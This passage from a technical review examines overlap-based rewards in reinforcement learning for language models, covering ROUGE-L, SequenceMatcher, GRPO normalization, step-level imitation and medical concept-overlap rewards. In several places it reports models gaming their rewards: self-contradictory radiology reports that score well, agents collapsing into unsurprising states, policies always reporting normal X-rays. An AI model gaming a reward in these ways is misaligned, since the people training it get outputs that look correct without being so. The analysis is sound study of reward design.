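The last rollout is the same wrong trace in both rows, but training strongly reinforces it in the first row and discourages it in the second.

A large enough weight on overlap can still give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. In the invented pair of sentences about a clot, the right one had an overlap of 0.22 and the one with the wrong drug had 0.90. At weight 1, their rewards are 1.22 and 0.90, so the right one still scores higher. The order reverses once the weight exceeds 1 / (0.90 − 0.22), or about 1.47. Since overlap never exceeds 1, a weight below 1 always keeps right answers ahead of wrong ones. *IRIS* (2026), which rewards similarity of meaning to reference steps in mathematics, has a wider margin because a correct answer is worth 2.

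A wrong trace can still be reinforced even when every right rollout scores higher than every wrong one. For example, eight rollouts at weight 1 might include a right one with an overlap of 0.2, a wrong one with 0.9, and six wrong ones with 0.2. The right rollout gets an advantage of +2.10, but the wrong one with an overlap of 0.9 also gets a positive advantage, +1.30.

### Evidence from other training runs

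A medical experiment comes close to isolating the effect in uniform groups. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with GRPO, using only two rollouts per question. Some runs added a reward for word overlap with a trace by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overlap was measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words found in both texts divided by the number found in either.

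When one of the two answers is right and the other wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1 with or without the ROUGE-L overlap, provided that correctness counts for more. The overlap changes the advantages only when both answers are right or both are wrong, and in those pairs it alone determines them. Before training, the model answered 65% of the test questions correctly. At that accuracy, both answers would be right or both wrong in at least 54% of pairs.

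Accuracy on 3,675 test questions was lower with ROUGE-L in the reward at all three training set sizes: 68.03% against 69.36% without it for 5,000 questions, 65.74% against 67.56% for 10,000, and 65.77% against 70.18% for 24,660. The two smaller gaps could be noise, since the runs without ROUGE-L also differ from each other by up to 2.6 points. The 4.4-point gap is less likely to be noise. Kansal and Jha suspect that such rewards encourage "aesthetic mimicry" instead of reasoning.

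Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gives the most direct test of whether the weight cancels out. Agents carrying out household tasks in a text-based game received a small extra reward for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of about the same size. In all three runs, the agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened and ended with a success rate of 1% or less, compared with 49.5% without the extra reward.

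A mathematics policy cannot make its reference solution more predictable in this way, so ROUGE-L is probably less exploitable. But success still fell to 23.4% when Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, which a policy cannot exploit. When overlap correlates only weakly with the quality of failed attempts, it would act much like that noise.

### Remedies and their costs

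The simplest protection is a gate that rewards overlap only when the answer is correct. A wrong trace then gets no reward for its wording, however heavily overlap is weighted. *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) used a gate with a learned model that scores the strategy behind a mathematical solution. Without the gate, accuracy peaked in the second pass through the data and fell in the third. The gate prevented this decline and helped most on the hardest problems.

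But a gate removes the signal that LambdaPO was meant to get from failed attempts, because groups with no right answer go back to zero advantage, as *HaPRL* (2026) notes of its own gated reward. The weight also still cancels in groups where every answer is right. Ranking right answers can be useful. Gwak and Ritter gained an average of 2.08 points over four tests by using a pattern in the model's uncertainty to rank traces that shared the majority answer. But a judge model rated correct traces selected by this measure slightly worse than randomly chosen correct ones, so the gain may not reflect better reasoning.

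*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses a softer gate, normalizing a reward model's scores separately among right and wrong answers. This keeps the scores within bounds set by correctness but still ranks the wrong answers. It is only worthwhile if the ranking is informative. In that study, the reward model's ability to place right answers above wrong ones averaged 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same check would be easy to run for ROUGE-L.

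Without the division by the standard deviation, the weight again controls how much the extra reward counts. At weight 0.1, the four failed rollouts would get −0.01, 0, 0 and +0.01. In Wang's experiment, this change alone raised success from about zero to 51.6%, but the same setup without the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so that reward still didn't help. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports better results without the division when rewards are dense and noisy.

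The drawback of removing the division is that rare successes affect the model less. According to the formulas in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, a group with one right answer in 16 then moves the model only about a quarter as far as an evenly split group, compared with half as far when the division is kept. Small rewards can also lose their effect entirely. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to call software tools, and it produced the correct format 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO and never without the division.

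Their own solution normalizes each reward separately before adding them, so a weight on the overlap would keep its effect in uniform groups. It improved accuracy and format in the tool-calling test. A similar method did badly with Wang's prediction reward, reaching 31.2% in one run and 42.2% in another.

A variance threshold drops groups whose rewards barely differ. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) similarly filters questions, keeping roughly the tenth on which its reward signal varies most between rollouts, because training on all of them led to collapse. This discards most of the data, and a large spread in overlap doesn't show that overlap tracks quality. A cruder method drops every group without a success. In Wang's experiment this prevented the collapse, but it removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step, and the final success rate was 39.6%, ten percentage points below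 training with no extra reward.

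## Matching an expert's next step and leaving the private reasoning unscored

A reward for word overlap across the whole trace, such as the ROUGE-L term in *LambdaPO*, lowers the score of every detour, including false starts and checks that a model may need to reach an answer. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (SRL; Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons freely and then writes one step of the solution, and only that step is scored for similarity to the expert's. Researchers at Google Cloud AI Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, designed SRL for small models facing problems they almost never solve, where an outcome reward gives them nothing to learn from.

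### From one solution to several prompts

In the mathematics experiments, the expert was DeepSeek's R1 model. Gemini 2.5 Flash reformatted R1's solutions as numbered steps with short titles, and the researchers discarded any that failed a format check.

A solution with N steps gives N − 1 training prompts. Prompt k contains the problem and the expert's first k − 1 steps, and its target is step k. Take a solution of 15 × 12 in three steps, with the titles left out:

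1. 15 × 12 = 15 × 10 + 15 × 2
2. 15 × 10 + 15 × 2 = 150 + 30
3. 150 + 30 = 180

The first prompt contains only the problem, and the target is step 1. The second contains the problem and step 1, and the target is step 2. There is no third prompt, so the last step, which usually states the answer, is never a target.

The policy is instructed to draft its thoughts between two tags, "as casual and as long as you want", and then to write only the next step. The reward does not depend on the text between the tags.

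### The SequenceMatcher ratio

The reward for a correctly formatted step is

R = 2M / T

where T is the combined length of the model's step and the expert's, and M is the length of the text that matches. Deng and colleagues compute it with SequenceMatcher, a tool in Python's *difflib*, a standard library for comparing texts. SequenceMatcher finds the longest unbroken run that occurs in both steps. It then searches in the same way to the left of that run and to its right, and keeps going until nothing more matches. M is the total length of all the runs. Identical steps score 1, and steps with nothing in common score 0.

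The F1 version of ROUGE-L is the same fraction with L, the length of the longest common subsequence, in place of M. M is never larger than L, but it can be smaller because SequenceMatcher keeps the longest run even if that rules out other matches. Suppose the expert writes "x is even because x + 2 is even" and the model writes "x + 2 is even so x is even". Each has nine words, counting signs and numbers. The longest run is "x + 2 is even", which ends the expert's step and begins the model's. On each side of that run, one of the steps has no words left to match, so M is 5 and the ratio is 0.56. ROUGE-L can skip words and match "x is even x is even", so L is 6 and the score is 0.67. SequenceMatcher therefore tends to penalize rearranged text more heavily than ROUGE-L does.

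Its result can also depend on which text comes first. Python's documentation gives the example of "tide" and "diet", which score 0.25 in one order and 0.5 in the other. A score based on the longest common subsequence of letters would be 0.5 in both orders.

SequenceMatcher also differs from ROUGE-L in comparing single characters rather than words when it receives ordinary text, so one wrong digit lowers the score less than a whole wrong number would. By default, SequenceMatcher treats frequent items as junk in sequences of 200 items or more. In a step of 200 characters, that would include the space and most common letters, so matches would have to start from rarer characters. Programmers can switch this off, which would be sensible for long steps.

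### Bad format and the variance filter

A badly formatted output scores −1, which can outweigh differences in how closely the other rollouts match the expert. Suppose seven of eight rollouts have ratios of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and the eighth is malformed. The −1 pulls the mean down to 0.40, so GRPO gives the malformed rollout an advantage of −2.63, while even the worst match gets +0.19. Training on such a group mainly teaches the model the format. Deng and colleagues say the method needs a model that already follows instructions reasonably well.

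They also drop any prompt whose rollout rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold, and keep sampling until the batch is full. Without this filter, GRPO would turn trivial differences in similarity into full-sized advantages.

But a serious error can also be a small difference in text. In the second prompt for 15 × 12, the expert's step scores 1.00, and the same step ending in "150 + 20" scores 0.96. If four of eight rollouts make this mistake and the other four match the expert's step, the standard deviation of their rewards is 0.019. A threshold of 0.02 would discard the group, even though its rewards perfectly separate right from wrong.

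### Results on competition mathematics

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard questions with R1's reasoning and solutions, holding out 60 of the questions for validation. They tested the model on AMC (an American mathematics competition), the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and Minerva Math. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the AMC and AIME columns averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The last column is the average of these scores, the Minerva score, and three further scores from single attempts at the AMC and AIME problems.

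| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 34.9 | 24.6 |
| Supervised, R1's reasoning | 26.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 20.2 | 16.6 |
| Supervised, R1's solutions | 36.2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 31.6 | 16.3 |
| Outcome reward | 52.0 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 33.8 | 24.5 |
| Supervised on solutions, then outcome reward | 37.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 30.1 | 17.4 |
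| Similarity, whole solution | 51.8 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 34.9 | 25.9 |
| SRL | 51.5 | 13.2 | 7.1 | 36.4 | 26.9 |
| SRL, then outcome reward | 52.1 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 36.4 | 28.3 |

The paper reports an average of 27.6 for SRL, but the seven scores in that row average 26.9, so the gain over the untrained model is 2.3 points rather than 3.0. The averages in the other rows match their scores. SRL solved three more AIME problems on the single attempts, which accounts for 1.4 of the 2.3 points. In the averages over 32 attempts, which are less noisy, SRL gained 2.2 points on AMC and 2.7 on the 2024 AIME but lost 0.4 on the 2025 AIME.

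The gap between SRL and supervised fine-tuning is much larger. Training the model to imitate R1 token by token lowered its score by about eight points, whichever of R1's texts it imitated. Deng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the demonstrations were long, difficult and few, and the model was small. In the BLEUBERI experiment, supervised fine-tuning did at least as well as the overlap reward on Qwen models, but the references there were ordinary replies to mostly simple writing prompts.

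An outcome reward did little to repair the damage. *POPE* (2026), which studies training on hard problems, offers a likely explanation. The researchers fine-tuned a model on short openings of expert solutions, each followed by a correct continuation from the model itself. The model's outputs became much less varied and stayed that way during reinforcement learning. On a hard problem, such a policy mostly writes near-copies of the same failed attempt, so there is no success for the outcome reward to reinforce. SRL avoids this starting point because the policy learns from text it sampled itself.

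Adding an outcome reward after SRL raised the average by another 1.4 points, although the 2024 AIME score over 32 attempts barely changed. In VentureBeat's *Google's new AI training method helps small models tackle complex reasoning*, I-Hung Hsu, one of the paper's authors, described SRL as a curriculum in which the model first learns to work step by step and the outcome reward then refines what it has learned. The order makes sense because the outcome reward covers the final answer, which SRL never scores.

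### One score per step or one for the whole solution

To test whether the division into steps matters, Deng and colleagues also trained the model to write a complete solution, which received one score for its similarity to R1's. The model trained this way averaged 25.9, between those trained with the outcome reward and with SRL. Scoring single steps added 1.0 point by the corrected average, mostly from the 2024 AIME and Minerva. The whole-solution reward did slightly better on AMC over 32 attempts.

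The variance filter made more difference than that. Without it, SRL averaged 24.7, almost the same as the untrained model and 1.2 points below the 25.9 from the whole-solution reward. The description of the whole-solution run does not mention a filter. If that run had none, this is the fair comparison, and scoring by steps produced a worse model than scoring whole solutions. SRL also gives the model a correct beginning to the solution in most prompts, while the whole-solution run gives none. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the whole SRL recipe than for step scores.

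### Why overlap may do less harm here

Expert steps in the prompt narrow down what the next step can be. Once the prompt includes "15 × 12 = 15 × 10 + 15 × 2", most competent solvers will write something close to "150 + 30", and a correct step will usually match the expert's better than an incorrect one. Short steps also differ less in length, and length differences caused much of BLEU's trouble with Gemini's long references.

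Leaving the thinking unscored also lets the model explore at length without lowering its reward, as long as the step at the end is good. Kansal and Jha did score the thinking in their medical experiment, multiplying its word overlap by a penalty for repetition. They note that this score encouraged the model to mention the right clinical terms but did not check whether the connections between them were valid.

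Training still shapes the unscored thinking, because GRPO also reinforces whatever thinking came before a well-matched step, whether or not it was sound. The advantage of not scoring the thinking is that the model isn't rewarded for making it sound like R1's. Rewarding a model for how its written reasoning sounds can teach it to leave things out.

*LeAct* (2026), by contrast, scores the reasoning by how much it improves the model's action. In a robotics task with cubes, the model chooses an action once with a piece of reasoning in its context and once without. An action scores 1 if its kind, cube and position are all right, and 0.1 if only its kind is right. The reward for the reasoning is the score with it minus the score without it. Reasoning that leads to a fully correct action therefore gets 1 if the model would otherwise have chosen the wrong kind of action, and 0.9 if it would have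 chosen the right kind but the wrong cube. Reasoning that does not improve the action gets no credit, even if the action was already right.

Deng and colleagues report that their models, especially after training with the outcome reward, plan ahead, return to thinking in the middle of a solution and check their answers. The evidence is a handful of selected examples. In one, the model looks for the smallest whole number that satisfies 3x > 2x + 1 and checks its answer by substituting 2, which confirms that 2 works without ruling out 1. Solution lengths hardly changed, so longer outputs do not explain the gains.

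### Commands in software engineering

In software work, reasoning is easy to separate from action because an agent writes some reasoning and then issues a command. Deng and colleagues turned 5,000 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet successfully repairing code into 134,000 prompts. The reward depended only on how the model's command compared with Claude's.

They then tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. SRL raised the model's success rate from 5.8% to 14.8% when it was given the files that needed changing, and from 3.2% to 8.6% when it also had to find them. SWE-Gym-7B, which another team made by supervised fine-tuning of the same starting model, scored 8.4% and 4.2%. Deng and colleagues call this a direct and fair comparison of the two methods, but SWE-Gym-7B dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, so SWE-Gym-7B cannot have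 learned from the same recordings as the SRL model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SRL would beat supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

SequenceMatcher suits commands because they are short and have fewer natural variants than paragraphs. But a single wrong character can make a command fail or change the wrong file. *STAR* (2026), which trains very small models to call software functions, uses a stricter comparison. It scores text arguments by ROUGE-L but gives credit for a number only if it is exactly right, a rule that would also catch "150 + 20".

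*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) largely replaced text similarity in code repair with a score from a 72-billion-parameter judge model. The judge is prompted with whether the policy's patch means the same as the human one, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes the reward. Exact matches still score 1, and patches that a program cannot parse score −1. This worked better than text similarity, which gave unreliable guidance at scores below 0.5. With the new reward, an 8-billion-parameter model gained 5.2 points on SWE-bench Verified to reach 38.5%. Like SRL, the method avoids running the code during training, which is slow and resource-intensive at scale.

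### Valid steps that the expert did not take

The prompt leaves more choices for the next step at the start of a solution than later on. In the first prompt for 15 × 12, the correct step "15 × 12 = 30 × 6" scores 0.62, while the incorrect step "15 × 12 = 15 × 10 + 15 × 3" scores 0.96.

Hsu told VentureBeat that SRL suits problems with "multiple valid strategies" and clear standards for good reasoning at each step. But the reward for each prompt is based on only one strategy. Deng and colleagues found that results improved further when they put the title of the expert's next step in the prompt. A title such as "Split 12 into 10 and 2" would give the policy a method, and the comparison would measure how well it carried out that method. But the policy would get less practice in choosing a method.

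*ActionOPD* (2026) allows for more than one good choice by sampling three responses from the teacher in each situation. If two contain action A and one contains action B, the policy receives a reward of 1.25 for A and 1 for B. As in SRL, the comparison leaves out the reasoning. A valid action that appears in none of the three responses receives 0, so the range of good choices the method can reward depends on how varied the teacher's responses are.

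During training, SRL also has the policy continue only from the expert's steps. On a test, the policy must continue from its own steps, including mistakes that R1 would not have made. Training afterwards with an outcome reward gives it practice writing complete solutions of its own. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) instead compares each step of a failed attempt with all the steps of a reference. An agent could exploit this by repeating one step that matches the reference, so the method credits each position in the reference at most once and only in forward order.

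None of these methods protects against a mistake by the teacher. If R1 had written "150 + 20" in the second step, a policy that copied the mistake would score 1.00 and one that corrected it would score 0.96. An outcome reward applied afterwards would favor the correction, but only if the mistake changed the final answer.

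## Word overlap and concept overlap in medical answers

One wrong word barely lowers the similarity score of a medical text, just as one wrong digit barely lowers that of a calculation. "No pneumothorax" and "small pneumothorax" differ by one word, but the second means the patient has air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Most medical experiments with overlap rewards score a final answer or an X-ray report, not the reasoning trace. The failures of these rewards are still relevant to traces, which contain the same drug names, findings and negations. Only two of the methods below score the trace, and both use a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between concepts.

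### A short answer against a long reference

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-U1*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on multiple-choice, calculation and free-text medical questions. A program could check the multiple-choice answers and the calculations. For example, one question asks for the fluid needs of a 68 kg patient, and any answer from 102.6 to 113.4 ml per hour counts as right. For free-text questions, the reward depended on a comparison with a reference answer. The models reasoned in writing before answering, but the comparison covered only the answer.

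The researchers first tried BLEU. In their example of its failure, the reference is a full sentence giving the weight ratio of fetus to placenta at term as about 6:1. The model answered "6:01" and got a BLEU of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to BLEU's emphasis on partial n-gram overlap, but the brevity penalty is enough to explain it. The reference has 20 words, so the penalty for a one-word answer is e^(1 − 20), or about 0.000000006. If the software splits the ratio into three tokens, the penalty is e^(1 − 22/3), or about 0.002. Even "6:1" could not score above 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the reported 0.01 is probably out of 100.

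In Med-U1, training with BLEU as the reward collapsed. The models tended to write only the key fact between the answer tags, while some reference answers were more than 400 characters long. The BLEUBERI models probably avoided this collapse because they wrote full replies, which were compared with other full replies.

Zhang and colleagues replaced BLEU with the average of ROUGE-L and an "exact match score", both out of 100. An answer with an average above 50 got a reward of 1, and any other answer got −1. They also tried each score alone, with a threshold of 40 for ROUGE-L and 70 for exact match. These are the test results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

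| Reward for free-text answers | ROUGE-L | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.22 | 52.87 |
| ROUGE-L alone | 40.32 | 61.46 |
| Exact match alone | 24.06 | 61.75 |
| Average of both | 39.69 | 69.80 |

Zhang and colleagues describe exact match as a word-level match with continuous values. It cannot require the answer to equal the reference, because an identical answer would also score 100 on ROUGE-L, and average exact match could then never be higher than average ROUGE-L. It may be the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, which would give "6:1" full marks. On that reading, "6:1" has an average of about 55 and passes the threshold, but so does "placenta" or any other single word from the reference.

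An answer that names the wrong drug can also pass. One question in the data asks which single drug is associated with shrinking tumors in 15–20% of patients with esophageal cancer. The reference answer names cisplatin in a sentence that repeats most of the question, then adds a second sentence about the drug. An answer that repeats the question's wording but names insulin has a ROUGE-L of 49, above the threshold of 40. The correct one-word answer, "cisplatin", has a ROUGE-L of 4 and fails. If exact match is the share of matching words, the averaged score accepts both answers.

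The threshold prevents GRPO from magnifying a trivial difference in wording between two answers on the same side of it, because both get the same reward. But it also turns a misleading similarity score into a pass or fail. In the earlier pair of sentences about a clot, the one with the wrong drug would pass the ROUGE-L threshold and the one with the right drug would fail.

The table is weak evidence of medical correctness because the researchers tested the models with the same scores they used as rewards. The calculation questions are better evidence, since a program could check those answers against a permitted range. On these questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 22.66% to 57.55%, compared with 43.34% after supervised fine-tuning.

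### Findings in X-ray reports

Chest X-ray reports are easier to score by content because they usually cover a small set of standard findings. CheXbert, a program that many radiology studies use, labels each of 14 observations in a report as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. *MRG-R1* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used these labels to reward a model that writes reports from X-rays.

They turned each report into a list of numbers: 1 for a finding that is present or uncertain, −1 for one that is absent and 0 for one the report does not mention. They left out the "No Finding" label, which leaves 13 numbers. The reward is based on the cosine similarity between the policy's list and the reference's. This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A margin m removes weak matches:

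reward = max((cosine − m) / (1 − m), 0)

Suppose the reference lists fluid around the lung and no pneumothorax. A report that agrees on both has a cosine of 1, whatever words it uses. If it doesn't mention pneumothorax, the cosine is 0.71, and if it lists one as present, the cosine is 0. Contradicting the reference therefore lowers the cosine more than omitting a finding does, whereas under BLEU either error might count as a difference of only one word.

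However, the labels omit details such as size and location, so a report that puts the fluid around the wrong lung can still get a full score. If the reference describes only a normal chest, all 13 numbers may be 0. Every rollout then has a cosine of 0, so the clinical reward cannot rank them.

Wang and colleagues compared this reward with several others on two X-ray collections. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for agreement with the reference on CheXbert's findings. The overlap reward combined BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr, an n-gram score from image captioning.

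| Training | IU X-Ray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 19.45 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.99 | 14.64 |
| Word overlap | 22.97 | 12.72 |
| Format only | 29.67 | 26.58 |
| Label similarity | 49.66 | 38.67 |
| Label similarity and format | 51.88 | 40.39 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the larger collection, training with the word-overlap reward made the model worse at reporting findings. Recall, the share of the reference's findings that the model reported, fell from 16.51% to 8.56%. The format reward did better than word overlap on both collections, although it depended only on whether the model put its reasoning and its report between the right tags. Wang and colleagues used CheXbert for both the label-similarity reward and the test, so label similarity may have succeeded partly because the model learned what CheXbert recognizes. That does not explain why word overlap did worse than the format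 reward, since neither reward used CheXbert.

The label reward applied only to the report, but it may also have shaped the unscored reasoning, as in SRL. Wang and colleagues found that this reasoning often resembled CheXbert's list of labels.

Word overlap can also reward a report that contradicts itself. In *Beyond N-grams*, Wang, Gao and colleagues began training with most of the weight on a mixture of a BLEU-type score, ROUGE-L, METEOR (a word-matching score that accepts synonyms), a format score and a bonus for medical keywords. One report from this phase had a high BLEU-type reward but mentioned both "diffuse interstitial opacities" and lungs that "are clear", which the researchers call reward hacking. The bonus, though capped, also rewards naming diseases the patient does not have, because a keyword counts even if the reference never mentions it.

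During training, the researchers gradually shifted the weight to a judge model that compared the meaning of the whole report with the reference. The example report from this later phase was coherent and close to the reference. The researchers tested each reward's contribution with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. Adding the judge raised the score on MIMIC-CXR from 0.258 to 0.271, but this does not show that the reports had fewer errors.

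*EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) combined three clinical scores into one reward. One was based on CheXbert's labels. The other two, RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore, compare medical terms and whether the report describes them as present or absent. RadGraph F1 is sensitive to exact wording, while RaTEScore accepts terms with similar meanings.

Clinical rewards did not work without prior fine-tuning. GRPO alone averaged 0.174 over seven clinical scores on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.440 for supervised fine-tuning alone. Normal X-rays far outnumber abnormal ones, so a policy can earn a good average reward by always reporting that nothing is wrong.

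To counter this, the researchers sampled five reports per X-ray and made a corrected copy of each by changing a sentence. For example, if a report said the heart was normal and the reference said it was enlarged, they replaced the wrong sentence with the one from the reference. Both versions then went into the same GRPO group. Because the rest of the report is the same, the difference in reward between them depends on the finding.

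After supervised fine-tuning, ordinary GRPO lowered the average to 0.423. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation raised it to 0.453, and adding the edited reports raised it to 0.472. Six of the seven scores were the rewards or close variants. The seventh, GREEN, which uses a language model to look for errors, also improved, from 0.358 to 0.383. RadGraph F1 fell slightly, from 0.294 to 0.284. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with supervised fine-tuning and other versions of GRPO, so the experiment does not show how a BLEU or ROUGE reward would have done.

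In a separate test on IU X-Ray, one clinical score was a poor substitute for another as a reward. Training on RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore lowered the average CheXbert F1 over the 14 observations from 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding a CheXbert reward raised it to 6.1%.

Counting errors by hand would be a better test of all these scores. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which word-overlap scores agreed only weakly with radiologists' judgments of factual accuracy, while scores based on findings tracked clinical errors more closely. But Zhang and colleagues warn that their clinical scores may not fully match expert judgments either.

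They did not ask their model for a separate reasoning trace because they consider a radiology report to contain the reasoning already. This is partly true, since a report connects what is visible in the image with a possible diagnosis, but many of its sentences only record what is visible. A larger share of a reasoning trace explains why one statement follows from another, and CheXbert has no labels for such explanations.

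### Counting concepts instead of words

Few medical questions outside radiology have a fixed list of 14 findings to check, so Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, used a much larger vocabulary, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). The UMLS, maintained by the US National Library of Medicine, assigns an identifier to every medical concept. "Heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" share one identifier, while heparin and warfarin have different ones.

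A program called scispaCy finds the concepts in the model's answer and in the reference. The reward is the F1 score of the two sets:

concept reward = 2 × number of shared concepts / (concepts in the answer + concepts in the reference)

In the clot example, the reference recommends heparin because the clot is acute. Candidate A recommends warfarin for the same reason, and candidate B recommends heparin for a recent thrombosis. Suppose scispaCy extracts only the drug and the condition, and gives "clot" and "thrombosis" the same identifier. Candidate A shares one of two concepts with the reference and scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. Candidate B shares both and scores 1.0, so the correct sentence now scores higher.

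This ranking depends on what counts as a concept. If "acute" and "recent" are separate concepts, each sentence has three concepts, and each candidate shares two with the reference. Both then score 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. If "clot" and "thrombosis" also have different identifiers, candidate B shares only heparin and falls to 0.33, while the candidate with the wrong drug stays at 0.67. Tanna and Jindal do not describe a filter that keeps drugs and diseases but drops words such as "acute".

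Errors in finding the concepts add noise. On a labelled clinical sample, 78% of the identifiers scispaCy assigned were correct, and it found 67% of those it should have. If it missed mentions independently, it would find both the drug and the condition in both the reference and candidate B about 20% of the time.

Negation is a bigger problem for concept overlap than for ROUGE-L. "The patient should not receive heparin because the clot is acute" contains the same medical concepts as the reference, so it scores 1.0 on concept overlap, compared with 0.95 on ROUGE-L.

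### The results on MedQA

Tanna and Jindal combined the concept reward with two others:

R = 0.6 × judge + 0.3 × concepts + 0.1 × consistency

The consistency term lowers the score of answers that repeat themselves. For the judge term, a fixed copy of the small model Phi-3-mini rates clinical accuracy, terminology, evidence and safety, and gives a probability to each mark from 0 to 5. Tanna and Jindal write that the reward favors probabilities concentrated on high marks, but their formula does something else:

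judge = 1 − H(p) / log₂ 6

H(p) is the entropy of the six probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. If the judge gives all its probability to one mark, H(p) is 0 and the reward is 1, whether that mark is 0 or 5. As written, the term with the largest weight therefore measures how certain the judge is and ignores whether the mark is good or bad, though the code may differ. On 500 answers from before training, this term had a correlation of 0.31 with whether the answer was right, compared with 0.38 for concept overlap and 0.44 for the combined reward.

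The weights also limit how much concept overlap can change the total reward. In the favorable version of the clot example, candidate B scores 0.5 higher on concept overlap, which adds only 0.15 after weighting. If candidate A's judge term is more than 0.25 higher than B's, A still gets the larger total reward despite naming the wrong drug.

For the main experiment, the researchers took questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical licensing exam questions, and removed the answer options so that models had to write an answer. They tested Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, on 500 questions. In runs where they removed one of the two main terms, they gave the other a weight of 0.9 and kept the consistency term at 0.1. Token F1 measures the overlap of single tokens between the model's answer and the reference answer.

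| Training | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.070 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.680 | 0.145 |
| Concepts without the judge | 0.592 | 0.143 |
| Judge without concepts | 0.667 | 0.162 |
| Combination | 0.700 | 0.202 |

Training with concept overlap but no judge produced 16 more correct answers than the untrained model, while supervised fine-tuning produced 60 more. Combining concept overlap with the judge produced ten more than supervised fine-tuning, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The combination also produced about 16 more than the judge without concepts, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.18). These results do not establish that concept overlap increased the number of correct answers.

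Tanna and Jindal say that an answer scores zero on exact match unless it reproduces the reference verbatim. As in Med-U1, this can't require the whole output to be identical to the reference. If it did, each exact match would have a token F1 of 1, and average token F1 would be at least as high as exact match, but it is far lower in every row. The figures would make sense if an answer counted as a match whenever it contained the reference, such as "ceftriaxone" in a paragraph about antibiotics. But then an answer that named several antibiotics could also pass.

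This reading changes the meaning of the paper's main result, the 39% rise in token F1 over supervised fine-tuning. Tanna and Jindal attribute the rise to more correct clinical content in answers that fail exact match, but shorter answers could also produce it. Token F1 is 0.14 when a 26-word answer contains a two-word reference, and 0.20 when an 18-word answer does. Cutting eight words of filler would therefore account for nearly all of the gain without making any answer more accurate.

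The results for other models were mixed. On Llama-3.2-3B, exact match rose from 0.570 with supervised fine-tuning to 0.650 with the combined reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO collapsed in every configuration, while supervised fine-tuning alone reached 0.775, the highest score in the study.

Tanna and Jindal applied concept overlap only to answers. They kept the judge because an answer can name all the right concepts in a nonsensical order and still score well. This objection is even stronger for a reasoning trace. For example, "Kidney failure raised the potassium" and "the potassium caused the kidney failure" contain the same concepts but reverse cause and effect, and could lead to different treatments.

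A trace may also mention diseases to rule them out. Suppose the reference trace contains ten concepts, and the policy's trace contains those ten and ten more from diagnoses that it correctly rejects. Its concept score is 2 × 10 / (20 + 10) = 0.67. A trace that went straight to the right diagnosis and contained exactly the reference's ten concepts would score 1.0. Training on this reward would therefore discourage a model from considering alternatives unless they also appear in the reference.

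### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph makes it possible to reward the connections between concepts. Each fact in the graph has a starting concept, a relation and an end concept, such as "heparin – may treat – thrombosis". A chain of these facts forms a path, which might lead from a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis.

Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Brittleness and Promise*, trained models to recognize good paths, hoping this would improve diagnosis. They searched the UMLS graph for paths of up to two steps that started from a concept in a note about an intensive-care patient. A path counted as valid if it ended at one of the patient's documented diagnoses. In the main task, the model saw a note with ten paths and had to pick the only valid one. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for any other, so it did not score the reasoning trace.

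Qwen2.5-7B became very good at choosing the correct path. The ROUGE-L between its choice and the correct path rose from 18.79 to 52.64 with supervised fine-tuning, and to 84.96 with GRPO added. But when the same model wrote the diagnoses for a patient, it scored 12.98, below the untrained model's 21.10. Other models trained on paths did better, and Qwen3-8B improved from 44.22% to 56.97% on diagnostic exam questions. Still, Khatwani and colleagues conclude that skill at judging paths does not reliably carry over to diagnosis.

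The definition of a valid path may be part of the reason. One of the paper's examples connects "elevated K", meaning high potassium, with "K excess" because both belong to a group of terms about chronic kidney disease. This path shows how the database groups the terms but doesn't explain why the patient has high potassium. When a model had to complete the path, it wrote "hyperkalemia", the usual medical name for the same condition, and the test marked it wrong because the wording didn't match "K excess".

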